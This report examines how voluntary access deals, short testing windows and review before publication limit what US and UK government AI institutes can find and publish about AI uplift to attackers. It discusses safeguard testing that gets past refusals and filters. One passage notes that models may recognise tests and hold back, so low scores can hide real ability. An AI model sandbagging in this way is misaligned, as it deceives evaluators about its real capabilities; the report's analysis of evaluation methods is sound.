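# How Voluntary Access and Pre-Publication Review Limit Government Findings on AI Uplift

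## What do the two government institutes test, and what is uplift?

The United States and the United Kingdom each run a government institute that tests advanced AI models. Both institutes try to find out, among other things, how much a model could help someone carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack. This help is usually called uplift, meaning how much better people do at a harmful task with an AI model than with the tools they already had. The institutes see unreleased models only when the companies that build them (the developers) agree to share them, and both developers and officials see draft results before the public does. What the public learns about uplift therefore depends partly on these arrangements and partly on the models.

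### The two institutes

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month it hosted the first major international summit on AI safety. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and took over from the Frontier AI Taskforce, a smaller state body launched earlier that year. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) says the institute was needed because most testing of the strongest models took place inside the companies that made them, with no common standard, and nobody outside could verify the results. It adds that some tests require secret knowledge about weapons that only governments hold. The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. In February 2025 it became the AI Security Institute, keeping the initials AISI.

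Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. It was set up as the US AI Safety Institute after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. NIST records that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

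The American institute's latest name followed President Trump's order that the government call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", which Leong (2026) reported on September 30 in *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence As Tech Leaders Agree*. By late October, the institute was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that some experts find the new term more aspirational than accurate. "SI" in a recent NIST title means the same thing as "AI" in an older one, and it doesn't indicate how capable the tested models are. Anyone searching for past results has to try all three American names and remember that "AISI" in a 2024 document can mean either country's institute.

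Neither institute can compel a developer to hand over a model. The UK government wrote in 2023 that its institute "is not a regulator", would take no responsibility for decisions to release a model, and would exchange information with companies on a voluntary basis. In the US, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists "voluntary agreements" with developers among the center's tasks. The first came in August 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding (a written statement of intended cooperation) that covers access to major new models before and after release. A company that declines may lose some goodwill in Washington or London, but it pays no fine.

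The developer's consent matters most for closed models that are not yet public. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters for anyone to download, so the US center needed no permission to evaluate the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. Once a closed model is on sale, government testers can use it as ordinary customers do, but only with its safeguards on and after the developer has decided to release it.

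The two bodies also have different responsibilities. In 2023 the British government gave its institute four areas to test: abilities that could help malicious users, harms to society, the strength of safeguards, and the risk that people lose control of an AI system. The US center covers a narrower range of dangers but has a wider set of other duties. It concentrates on what it calls "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and leads only unclassified evaluations. It also assesses rival countries' systems and represents American interests abroad against regulation that it considers burdensome. In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) listed the center's focus areas as the adoption of AI at home, the adoption of American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and the protection of American AI from adversaries. The list had no separate entry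 for uplift to attackers. Gaps in what the center publishes on uplift can therefore result from its priorities as well as from limited access or secrecy.

### Three kinds of evidence

The British founding paper comes close to the idea of uplift when it refers to a model's ability to "meaningfully lower barriers for a human attacker". NIST uses the word more loosely. In March 2026 it wrote of "workforce or productivity uplift", meaning the ordinary gains of people at work. This report uses "uplift" only for harmful tasks. People cite three quite different kinds of test as evidence for or against uplift in this sense.

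A capability test measures whether the model can do a task. It is usually an automated benchmark, a fixed set of questions or exercises that software poses and grades. A current example is DualChem, a benchmark for chemistry risks that Scale AI released in October 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Benchmarks are fast and easy to repeat, which makes them attractive to a tester with little time. The US center has drafted guidance on how to run them, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* opened the draft for comment until March 31, 2026. The draft includes a warning, reported by the trade publication Executive Gov, that benchmarks work best for structured tasks with answers that a grader can verify, and less well where a person is part of the process. That warning applies to testing how much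 a chatbot helps an attacker.

Measuring uplift also requires a baseline to compare the model's score with. Suppose a model correctly answers 70% of a set of questions on virology methods. The model may add little if a biology student with a search engine also gets 70%, but it may add a lot if the student gets 15%. NIST has pointed out, in a post on measurement science, that many AI evaluations lack a human or other non-AI baseline of this kind. Without one, a capability score shows what the model knows, but readers have to guess how much uplift it provides.

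Low scores can also mislead. Testers have to draw out a model's full ability through better prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training, which is called elicitation. If they do too little of it, the model looks weaker than it is. In 2023, the UK government called this problem the "evaluation-capability gap" and put it on the institute's research agenda.

Safeguard tests instead measure whether an attacker can get a model to answer dangerous requests despite its protections. Developers train their models to refuse such requests and add filters to block what the training misses. Testers try to get past these safeguards, using methods that range from automated or hand-written attacks on the whole system to close study of a single component, such as one filter. The founding paper stated that safeguards of that time could not stop determined people from misusing AI systems. But a successful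 attack shows only that a safeguard can be bypassed, not that the model can give dangerous help. If the model has no useful information about nerve agents, getting past its refusals produces only incorrect chemistry. Safeguard tests matter much less for open-weight models, because a user who has the parameters can train the refusals away.

Human uplift studies measure uplift directly. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei et al., 2026) describes them as comparing how people perform with AI to how they would have performed without it, usually through a randomized controlled trial (RCT). An RCT randomly assigns people to work with or without the model, so that the groups are alike in other respects and a difference in results can be attributed to the model.

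In a hypothetical trial, 100 volunteers with some biology training attempt a harmless laboratory procedure that resembles one step in making a pathogen. Fifty may use the internet but no AI, and the other 50 may use the internet and the new model. Ten people (20%) succeed without the model, and 16 (32%) succeed with it. The measured uplift is 12 percentage points, and success is 1.6 times as common with the model.

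That number depends on what "without it" means. Suppose the comparison group had been allowed to use last year's model, and 14 of its 50 members had succeeded. The uplift of the new model would then be 32% minus 28%, or 4 points. The 12 points measure uplift over having no AI, and the 4 points measure uplift over having the older model. A government deciding whether AI has made an attack more likely wants the 12-point figure, while a developer deciding whether one more release changes anything will tend to ask for the 4-point figure. If every model adds 4 points and each study compares a new model only with the one before it, no single report will look alarming even as the total uplift grows.

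A model can also do well on one kind of test and badly on another. It might answer nearly every written question about a procedure, and testers might get past its refusals within a day, yet novices who use it might do no better in the lab because they lack hands-on practice. Or it might fail to complete a cyberattack alone but still save a competent hacker days of work. Capability and safeguard tests give grounds, often good ones, for inferring whether a model provides uplift, but they do not measure uplift. A report that a model "does not provide uplift" therefore means much less if it is based only on a benchmark.

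### What a sound uplift study needs

The US center is now writing guidance on this subject. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), dated November 24, invites comments until February 22, 2027, on the initial public draft of SP 2400-801, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*.

Researchers have meanwhile proposed their own standards. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) starts from a framework well known in the social sciences, which William Shadish and co-authors set out in 2002. The framework distinguishes four ways an experiment's conclusion can be valid. The invented trial illustrates what each would require.

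Statistical conclusion validity concerns whether the difference between the groups could be due to chance. With 50 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval around the 12-point result runs from about minus 5 to plus 29 points. The trial is therefore compatible both with no uplift and with a model that more than doubles the success rate. With 500 people in each group and the same percentages, the interval would narrow to roughly 7 to 17 points. A finding of "no statistically significant uplift" from a small trial is thus weak evidence that there is none, and readers need the interval to see how much uplift remains plausible.

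Internal validity concerns whether the model caused the difference between the groups. Random assignment is the main safeguard, but what participants do afterward can weaken it. If ten members of the comparison group consult a chatbot at home, they raise their group's score and shrink the measured uplift. If the weakest participants in one group give up and the analysis leaves them out, the result can overstate or understate uplift, depending on which group they were in.

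Construct validity is the degree to which a study measures what it is supposed to measure. No responsible tester asks volunteers to make a pathogen, so every study substitutes a harmless organism, a written plan or a quiz. A written plan can be excellent and still fail in the laboratory. What a trial measures also depends on whether the model's refusals are switched on. A trial with refusals on estimates how much the public product helps people who cannot get past them, while a trial with refusals off comes closer to measuring the help a skilled attacker would get.

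External validity is whether a result holds outside the study. Paid volunteers with one free afternoon differ from a committed group with months to spend. Users also get better at working with AI, and developers replace their models, sometimes before a study of the old model is finished.

Kelly and colleagues add a principle of transparency, repeatability and verification to these four. Other people must be able to see how a trial ran and check it. This principle is the hardest to satisfy in government work on weapons, because the protocol itself may contain dangerous detail and the developer may regard facts about its model as confidential. A study can meet the four older standards without outsiders being able to confirm that it did.

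For the RAND report *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run such trials and found methodological problems at every stage of a study. The remedies they recorded include shared libraries of standard tasks, which make trials comparable, and versioned testing infrastructure, which preserves a record of exactly what the testers ran. Neither remedy is much use to an institute that has a model only briefly and must ask before publishing the details.

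### From access to publication

Five steps separate a developer's model from a published finding about it, and the finding can be lost or reduced at each step.

1. Access. The developer decides whether to share the model, when, and in which version. If it shares nothing, there is no finding before release. If it shares only the version with full safeguards, the testers may never learn what the model underneath can do.
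2. Testing. The institute has until the end of the access window, the period before release in which outsiders can use the model. A planned trial may turn into a benchmark for lack of time, and hurried elicitation can make the model look weaker than it is.
3. Review. The developer, other parts of government or both read the draft. Such a reading can be anything from a check of the facts to a right of approval, and it can remove numbers, methods or whole passages.
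4. The decision to publish. Officials may keep the result inside government or pass it to the developer alone. The UK government promised in 2023 to share findings "appropriately", which leaves room for both, and the US institute planned from the start to give Anthropic and OpenAI private feedback on how to make their models safer.
5. Publication. The result may come out as a full government report, or as a few lines in a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and safeguards. The choice of comparison and the wording are settled here.

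Public debate tends to focus on outside evaluators' access. After leading AI companies committed to grant it, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examined how to make sure that access yields useful results.

Suppose the institute in the invented trial found 12 points of uplift over the internet alone and 4 points over last year's model. The developer's reviewers object that the first comparison is out of date, and officials worry that describing the laboratory task would help the wrong people. The system card then states only that government testers found that the model performed similarly to its predecessor. This is true, but a reader could not recover the 12 points from it. If the developer had refused access, or officials had kept the report to themselves, the reader would have found nothing and could not have distinguished either case from a model that nobody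 had tried to test.

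## What do the access agreements commit developers to?

The public documents commit developers to very little. Since 2023 the two governments have announced testing arrangements with most of the leading American developers, but the published texts are statements of intent, and a company can depart from them without penalty. Neither government appears to have released the documents containing the terms that matter most to a tester, such as when a developer must provide a model and who may edit the results.

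### The Bletchley understanding

The arrangements go back to the British government's November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, where governments and companies announced a plan for testing new models. People soon disagreed about what the companies had promised, and press accounts added to the confusion. The testing plan was a separate text from the Bletchley Declaration, which was a statement by governments. But Silicon UK's *OpenAI, Anthropic To Share AI Models With US Government* describes the Declaration as the result of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreeing to voluntary safety testing.

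Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, made an ambiguous statement about the plan. Many people took it to mean that the companies would submit each new model to the UK institute before release. The plan itself does not seem to contain such a promise from any named company.

In the spring of 2024, Politico reported, citing four people close to the matter, that OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models and that neither had let the UK institute test them first. Anthropic, which had released new models in March, had not yet allowed the institute to test models before release either. Critics accused the companies of breaking their word.

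In public, the companies raised practical objections. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called testing before release "a nice idea but very difficult to implement", and said the company was working with the institute on how to do it. Nick Clegg, who then ran global affairs at Meta, objected to companies "jumping through hoops in each and every single different jurisdiction" and said Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. One commentator on AI policy wrote that staff at the UK institute and at one of the companies had privately called the Politico story very wrong, but could say little more because facts about unreleased models are secret. This is hearsay, though secrecy is a believable reason for the lack of detail.

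Nobody has produced a written commitment that the companies broke. The stronger complaint is that they must have known what governments and the public believed and did not correct it. Either way, the UK institute had no enforceable promise.

Access then improved without one. *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024) reported that the institute had tested 16 models by November 2024, including one from OpenAI. Officials said that companies had come forward because the institute was "world leading", and that the government's promised legislation would make it easier to work with more of them. The total doesn't show how many of the models were tested before release.

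### The American memoranda of 2024

The memoranda that Anthropic and OpenAI signed with the US center in August 2024 were the first documents to mention pre-release access explicitly. According to NIST, each one "establishes the framework" for the center to receive "major new models", which is weaker than a duty to provide them. NIST did not define "major" or specify a number of days for pre-release access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used broader terms in a statement quoted by SC Magazine, welcoming an agreement on "pre-release testing of our future models".

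Altman added that it was important for this to happen at the national level. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* treats the remark as an indirect criticism of SB 1047, a California safety bill then awaiting the governor's decision. Unlike the memoranda, the bill would have penalized companies that broke its rules.

According to the 2024 announcement, the American institute also planned to work closely with its British counterpart on feedback to the two companies. Two years later, the White House asked the same companies to keep new models from the British until American testers had finished.

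### The British memoranda of 2025

In 2025, Britain published three memoranda in the name of the UK institute's parent department: *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities*, *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* and *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities*. Unlike the American memoranda, all three are public in full.

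| Company | Published | What the text offers the UK institute | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | February 14, 2025 | The parties "will continue their research collaboration" on the capabilities and security risks of AI | No end date |
| OpenAI | July 21, 2025 | Cooperation "may include expanding the existing partnership", with a new program for sharing technical information | No end date |
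| Google DeepMind | December 11, 2025 | "priority technical access to its frontier models", along with joint research and more exchange of information | 36 months |

The rest of the three texts is mostly about chatbots for public services, sites for data centers, scientific research and help for start-ups. None of the three contains the words "before release". Google DeepMind's "priority technical access" comes closest to promising access at that stage, but it is unclear whether the priority is over the public, other governments or only other customers. OpenAI's "may include" does not commit it to anything. None of the texts mentions biological or chemical weapons, or specifies who may publish a result or read it first.

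Each memorandum ends with nearly the same sentence. The Anthropic and OpenAI versions describe the document as "voluntary, not legally binding, and without prejudice to any binding agreements", and the Google DeepMind version specifies "existing or future" agreements. Under these terms, either side can stop cooperating, but any binding contract between them still applies. A company that hands over an unreleased model will almost certainly want such a contract, at least to keep the model confidential, though the sentence does not prove that one exists.

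These agreements matter mainly for what they leave developers free to do. Anthropic could withhold a new model from the UK institute and continue joint research on older ones without breaching its memorandum.

### The American agreements of May 2026

On May 5, 2026, the US center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of companies in the American scheme to five. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* is the fullest public description of how the center gets the models it tests. The agreements cover testing before and after release. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. NIST did not name the models.

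The announcement's most useful detail for understanding uplift is that developers "frequently" give the center models with reduced or removed safeguards. "Frequently" implies that they sometimes do not, and NIST did not specify which developers or models.

Staff from across government may join the evaluations and send feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of specialists in AI and national security. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and the findings of those tests may be classified too. NIST described the purposes of the agreements as sharing information, prompting voluntary product improvements, and giving government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and international competition, but did not list informing the public as a purpose.

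NIST also wrote that the center had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* quotes a spokesperson confirming that the arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs". The August 2024 description is therefore out of date, and outsiders don't know which parts of it still apply.

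The announcement disappeared from the government website within a week. Rozen (2026), in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, reported for Reuters on May 11 that the link led to an error page and later to the center's own site. The Commerce Department and the White House did not immediately respond to questions. In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* still described the removal as unexplained. The announcement's opening paragraph survives in an email bulletin NIST had sent to subscribers.

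Deleting the page removed the best public evidence of what the agreements contain, but two people familiar with the center's work told Transformer that testing was continuing as before. The legal position has not changed much either. The Next Web described the five-company scheme as voluntary and without a legal basis, and Rozen, Acharya and Shakil reported that the Trump administration would ask companies to submit models voluntarily for cybersecurity tests under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026.

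### The terms that nobody outside has read

Neither government appears to have released a testing agreement with any developer, either on its own initiative or in answer to a freedom of information request. The following terms are therefore unknown for every company:

- how long before release a developer must deliver a model, and what happens if it arrives late;
- which models count as "major", and whether an update to an existing model does;
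- whether the testers may demand a version without safeguards, or may train the model further themselves;
- whether the developer must tell the testers when it changes the model after they have finished;
- who may read a draft report, for how long, and with what power to change it;
- whether an institute may state publicly that a developer refused it access;
- how either side can end the arrangement.

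British ministers have also declined to disclose which models the UK institute has seen. In January 2026, a questioner in Parliament noted that Google DeepMind had given the institute Gemini 3 before release, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Kanishka Narayan, a junior technology minister, replied that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested", citing commercial and security sensitivities (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The minister added that the institute aims to publish results where it can.

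There are decent reasons for this policy. News that a government is testing a model reveals that a release is near, which competitors and investors would like to know. But the policy makes a missing result harder to interpret, because readers usually have to rely on the developer to disclose whether the institute ever had access to the model.

### What a developer can decide

Under these terms, a developer controls most of what happens before testing starts, including whether to take part. Five companies have agreed to take part in the American scheme, but Meta, which took part in the Bletchley plan, is not one of them.

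A participating developer still chooses which models to hand over. Companies release models every few weeks, in several sizes and with frequent small updates, and they keep some for their own use. The phrase "major new models" may or may not cover a cheaper model with nearly the same abilities, or an update that makes an existing model much better at chemistry. The developer is the first to know what has changed, and may be the only one who knows that an unreleased model exists.

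Which version of a model testers receive can matter as much as which model they receive. Between May and August 2025, OpenAI worked with the UK institute on the biological safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI supplied non-public prototypes of safeguard systems and test models without guardrails. With both, testers can examine the safeguards separately from the model's underlying knowledge.

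The developer also largely controls the timing, since no public text sets a minimum period. It can deliver a model early, while the model may still change, or late, when the launch date is already fixed.

Nothing in the public memoranda lets a company forbid a topic, and the AI Security Institute presents independence "in choosing which risks to evaluate for" as one of the advantages of government testers. But a developer can still influence which risks they study through the access it provides. If it gives testers a full set of tools for running cyberattacks but only the standard version of the model, which refuses harmful requests, they will learn a lot about cyber uplift and little about biological uplift, even though nobody has ruled biology out.

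### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

The developer's own government can also influence these choices. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department barred people who are not US nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The ban covered foreign employees of American companies and cyber defenders in partner countries. Anthropic suspended both models for all users the next day, and the department lifted the order less than three weeks after issuing it, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

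A less formal kind of control came in August. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relays a CNBC report, based on two people familiar with the matter, that the administration had begun approving the lists of partners who could use the companies' most advanced models. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed that.

On September 1, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, for approved partners only, without first giving it to the UK institute. Lucy Fisher and Madhumita Murgia first reported this in the Financial Times. According to The Next Web's retelling, *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, no developer had previously withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Given what Politico reported in 2024, that can be true only of recent years. Ruberry (2026) also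 wrote, in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, that Anthropic had declined to submit the model.

Anthropic has not explained its decision. Its launch announcement described the model as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and said the company was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad. British officials told the Financial Times they feared a wider protectionist shift among American companies. Publicly, a Cabinet Office spokesperson stressed that the institute was still working with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release only the previous week, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

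Two weeks later, on September 24, Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge of Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the UK institute until American testers had examined them. According to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), Politico relied on a senior administration official and one person familiar with the matter. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. The official, quoted in Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026), said that these are American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". The stated aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models.

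A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Politico wrote that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far.

The known facts fit somewhat better with a US government decision to keep Mythos 5.1 from the British than with a decision by Anthropic. The administration was reportedly already approving partner lists in August, and Anthropic referred to the US government when it discussed wider access in its announcement. In the week of the Financial Times story, Anthropic also gave the older Mythos 5 to ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, which suggests that it was not avoiding foreign testers in general.

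The main counterevidence is that OpenAI shared GPT-6 Astra with the UK institute at about the same time. Either American testers had already finished with Astra, or the official overstated how consistently the policy applied to frontier models, but no party has said which.

It is also unclear how many other models the request affected. On September 22, two days before the Politico story, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The trade site IT Pro asked both companies whether they had withheld these models from the UK institute, but neither had answered by the time it published *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

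The administration then changed its mind. The Telegraph reported on October 11 that American developers could again share models with the UK institute before release, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Representatives of President Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. Neither decision involved a new law or, as far as is known, a formal order.

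A missing British result for a model launched between the start of September and October 11 may therefore reflect a decision in Washington. If anything, it is slight evidence that the model was strong, rather than too weak to be worth testing, because a government that wants to secure its own systems first will worry most about the models that are best at attacking them.

### The case for voluntary terms

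Voluntary cooperation has nevertheless given testers access that might have been hard to obtain by law. In a 2025 post about its work with the US center, the AI Security Institute said Anthropic and OpenAI had provided the in-depth access it needed, "including non-public tooling and safeguard details". Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes these collaborations as voluntary and notes that the two companies published their own accounts of them.

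A law can require a company to deliver a model by a certain date, but it is harder to write one that makes engineers explain how a filter works, build a special version without safeguards, or answer a tester's questions on a Sunday night before launch. Companies do these things when they expect to benefit, and they often do benefit. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found, according to Transformer, but none that the US center found.

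That contrast also suggests that more than a lack of legal powers limits a testing body. The British institute has almost six times the funding of the American one and more than three times its staff. It may also just get more credit in print, since the US center can pass its findings to developers privately.

However, the record of cooperation is strongest for safeguard tests, which developers have a particular reason to welcome. When a tester finds a way past a filter, the company can repair the filter and announce the fix. A finding that the model itself makes an attack easier has no such quick fix, and it may delay a launch or invite regulation. The generous access of 2025 is therefore good evidence that companies will help testers find weaknesses in their safeguards, but much weaker evidence that they will help a government measure uplift and publish the result. Proposals for compulsory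 testing are aimed mainly at measuring uplift and publishing the results.

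## How do short access windows change what a test can find?

A developer that shares a model before release usually gives outside testers a few days or weeks with it. Testers can sometimes find a dangerous ability in that time, but they can rarely rule one out. Short tests therefore tend to understate what a model can do, and readers of the published result have little way of telling by how much.

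### Why a test result is a lower bound

If a model breaks into a practice computer system during a test, it has the ability to do so. If it fails, the task may be too hard for it, but it may also have failed because the prompt was poor, a tool broke, the model refused, or the testers were unlucky. An attacker with better prompts or more patience could later succeed at the same task, so a model's test performance is a lower bound on its ability.

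Luck is the easiest of these to quantify. Suppose a model succeeds at a task in 2% of attempts, and each attempt is independent. The probability that it fails ten times in a row is 0.98¹⁰, or 82%, so testers who try ten times have only an 18% chance of seeing it succeed. With 100 attempts, the chance rises to 87%. The probability of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the success rate per attempt.

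| Success rate per attempt | Seen at least once in 10 attempts | In 50 attempts | In 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 39% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 87% |
| 10% | 65% | 99% | over 99.9% |

The same arithmetic limits what testers can conclude from failure. Ten failures in a row rule out, at 95% confidence, only success rates above about 26%. A hundred failures in a row lower that limit to about 3%. An attacker using the model with a 2% success rate has a 95% chance of at least one success in 149 attempts, which software can run unattended.

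A rare success helps an attacker most when the attacker can recognize it. Someone trying to break into a computer knows at once whether an attempt has worked and can ignore the failures. A novice who asks for a laboratory procedure 100 times and gets two good answers may not know which two are good. The difference between 10 and 100 attempts therefore matters more for cyber uplift than for biological uplift.

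More attempts don't help if every attempt fails for the same reason. For example, a model that writes its commands in a format the testers' software can't read will keep failing. If finding and fixing a fault like this raises the success rate from 2% to 10%, the testers' chance of seeing at least one success in ten attempts rises from 18% to 65%. Without the fix, they would need about 52 attempts to have the same chance. Finding these faults is slow because people have to read through records of failed attempts.

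Scores can also be too high. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains that testers overestimate a model's ability if they tune their prompts on the same tasks they use for the final score, so the institute keeps the two sets separate. A hurried tester may also miss a grading error in the model's favor. Still, most problems in a rushed test make the model look weaker.

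### The o1 tests of December 2024

The joint report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the names the two institutes used at the time, gives a step-by-step account of testing against a deadline. The model was OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers. It is long outdated, but the difficulties that the testers described are not specific to it. They had the model for "a limited period of access" before its release and worked as follows:

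1. Staff ran preliminary versions of the tests on a separate "development set" of tasks and read the results, looking for problems that might be holding the model back.
2. They adjusted prompts and test environments to fix what they found.
3. They ran the full set of tests.
4. Some problems remained, so they returned to the development set and tried to make them less frequent.
5. They ran the full set again, reviewed the results and wrote their report.

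Much of this work compensated for weaknesses in the early version of o1, which had trouble formatting its output and calling tools, such as the command line it needed for hacking tasks. The testers changed their prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors, but they warned that a version better optimized for tool use might still do better on many of the tests.

The American institute used Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking challenges from professional competitions, and gave each model ten attempts at every challenge. o1 solved 18 of the challenges (45%) at least once, and the best of the older models tested solved 14 (35%). By the report's formula, each percentage has a standard error of about 8 points. On a single attempt, o1 averaged 35% and the best older model 30%. Going from one attempt to ten therefore raised o1's score by 10 points, which equals its lead over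 the best older model with ten attempts.

The British institute used 47 challenges, 32 of them unpublished. Within ten attempts, o1 solved 79% of the challenges that experts had rated "technical non-expert" level, and the best older model solved 90%. Both models solved 46% of the challenges at the "cybersecurity apprentice" level.

o1 did better than the older models in the American tests but the same or worse in these British ones. The difference in tasks may fully explain this, but the faults in tool use could also have made o1 fail some of the easier British challenges. The institutes cautioned that their software might suit some models better than others, and the older models had been on sale for weeks or months, so people had had time to learn to use them well. The data, including the 79% and 90% figures, can't support the conclusion that o1 offered a novice hacker nothing new.

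US AISI and UK AISI expected users to discover techniques that would improve the model's performance, and wrote that "clearer conclusions could be reached" with a longer testing period, more resources, more varied agent designs and monitoring after release. They also spent much less on running the model than a person doing the same tasks would have cost, which is another reason to think the results might be too low. The report's error bars cover the choice of tasks and random variation, but not these limits or how better software around the model might have changed the scores.

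### What matters besides time

Two institutes with the same number of days can learn very different amounts, depending on what the developer gives them.

A short access window can mean testing an early version of the model, which may have faults that the developer later fixes, as with o1. The AI Security Institute has considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which are available earlier and similar enough to the one that the public will get, but it called the definition of "similar enough" an open scientific question. Developers' own tests have the same problem. In a survey for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's twice-yearly grading of AI companies, Google DeepMind reported "very minor" further training of Gemini 3.1 Pro after its final safety tests. The model card summary had not mentioned this training. The changes were probably harmless,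 but outsiders could not check.

Safeguards can hide what a model can do. Testers may receive the model as customers will, with all its filters, or with the filters off but its trained refusals intact, or as a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. With the first two, testers may spend days getting past refusals before they can measure anything else. The AI Security Institute has asked for both the helpful-only model and the release version, with the ability to switch safeguards on and off.

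Query limits restrict how many attempts testers can make. On Cybench, each attempt at a challenge could take up to 100 messages, so ten attempts at each of 40 challenges could take up to 40,000 messages for one model, and the o1 procedure called for two full runs. With 100 attempts per challenge, a single run could take 400,000 messages. A daily cap that no ordinary customer would notice can therefore prevent testers from making enough attempts to detect a 2% success rate.

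*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers also benefit from reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. It helps them distinguish a refusal or unusually poor effort from a real inability. This matters more now that models are better at recognizing tests, because a low score is weak evidence of inability if the model's reasoning suggests that it was holding back.

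All of this is still black-box access, in which testers send queries and read the responses. Charnock and colleagues distinguish it from grey-box access, which gives testers partial access to the model's inner workings or lets them train it further, and white-box access, which gives them full access. Training a model on examples from a dangerous field (fine-tuning) can bring out abilities that prompts miss, so it gives a better estimate of the most an attacker could get from the model.

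Grey-box testers can also save time by looking at the probability a model assigns to each possible next piece of text. They can read off a 2% chance of a particular short answer, while a black-box tester might need hundreds of queries to estimate it. This works less well for a long hacking task, because the model may take a hundred steps and succeed by many different routes.

Finally, testers need information from the developer. They can use a description of how the filters work to decide where to look for weaknesses, and the developer's own test results to check whether the scores they got are suspiciously low. A developer can help with that check without sharing its results. OpenAI, for example, told METR, an independent evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal ones.

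Better access can partly make up for a short window, but Charnock and colleagues argue that it can't replace time altogether. Testers need time to use each additional form of access. For example, a team with four days left would get little help from a thousand pages of internal documentation.

### How much access developers report giving

The best public figures on access come from developers. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that at least one outside evaluator of its o3 model had received a helpful-only version. For the longest continuous access, OpenAI chose the answer "more than two weeks", which the other options imply means between two and three weeks. Evaluators still had query limits, though higher ones than customers had. xAI reported that no independent organization had tested its model before release.

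OpenAI gave the same answers about GPT-5 for the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 *AI Safety Index*. Google DeepMind reported giving testers more than three weeks of access to Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the filters relevant to each tester's field switched off and query limits again raised but not removed. One of the five companies that responded chose the longest access option, more than five weeks. By then xAI also reported outside testing before release.

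The newest round, from July 2026, shows no clear move toward longer windows. It includes only two companies' answers on duration, both "more than two weeks". OpenAI (for GPT-5.5) and Meta reported providing helpful-only versions, and Google DeepMind again reported switching off filters. All three capped queries. The Future of Life Institute lists no answer from Anthropic on the level of access or on query limits.

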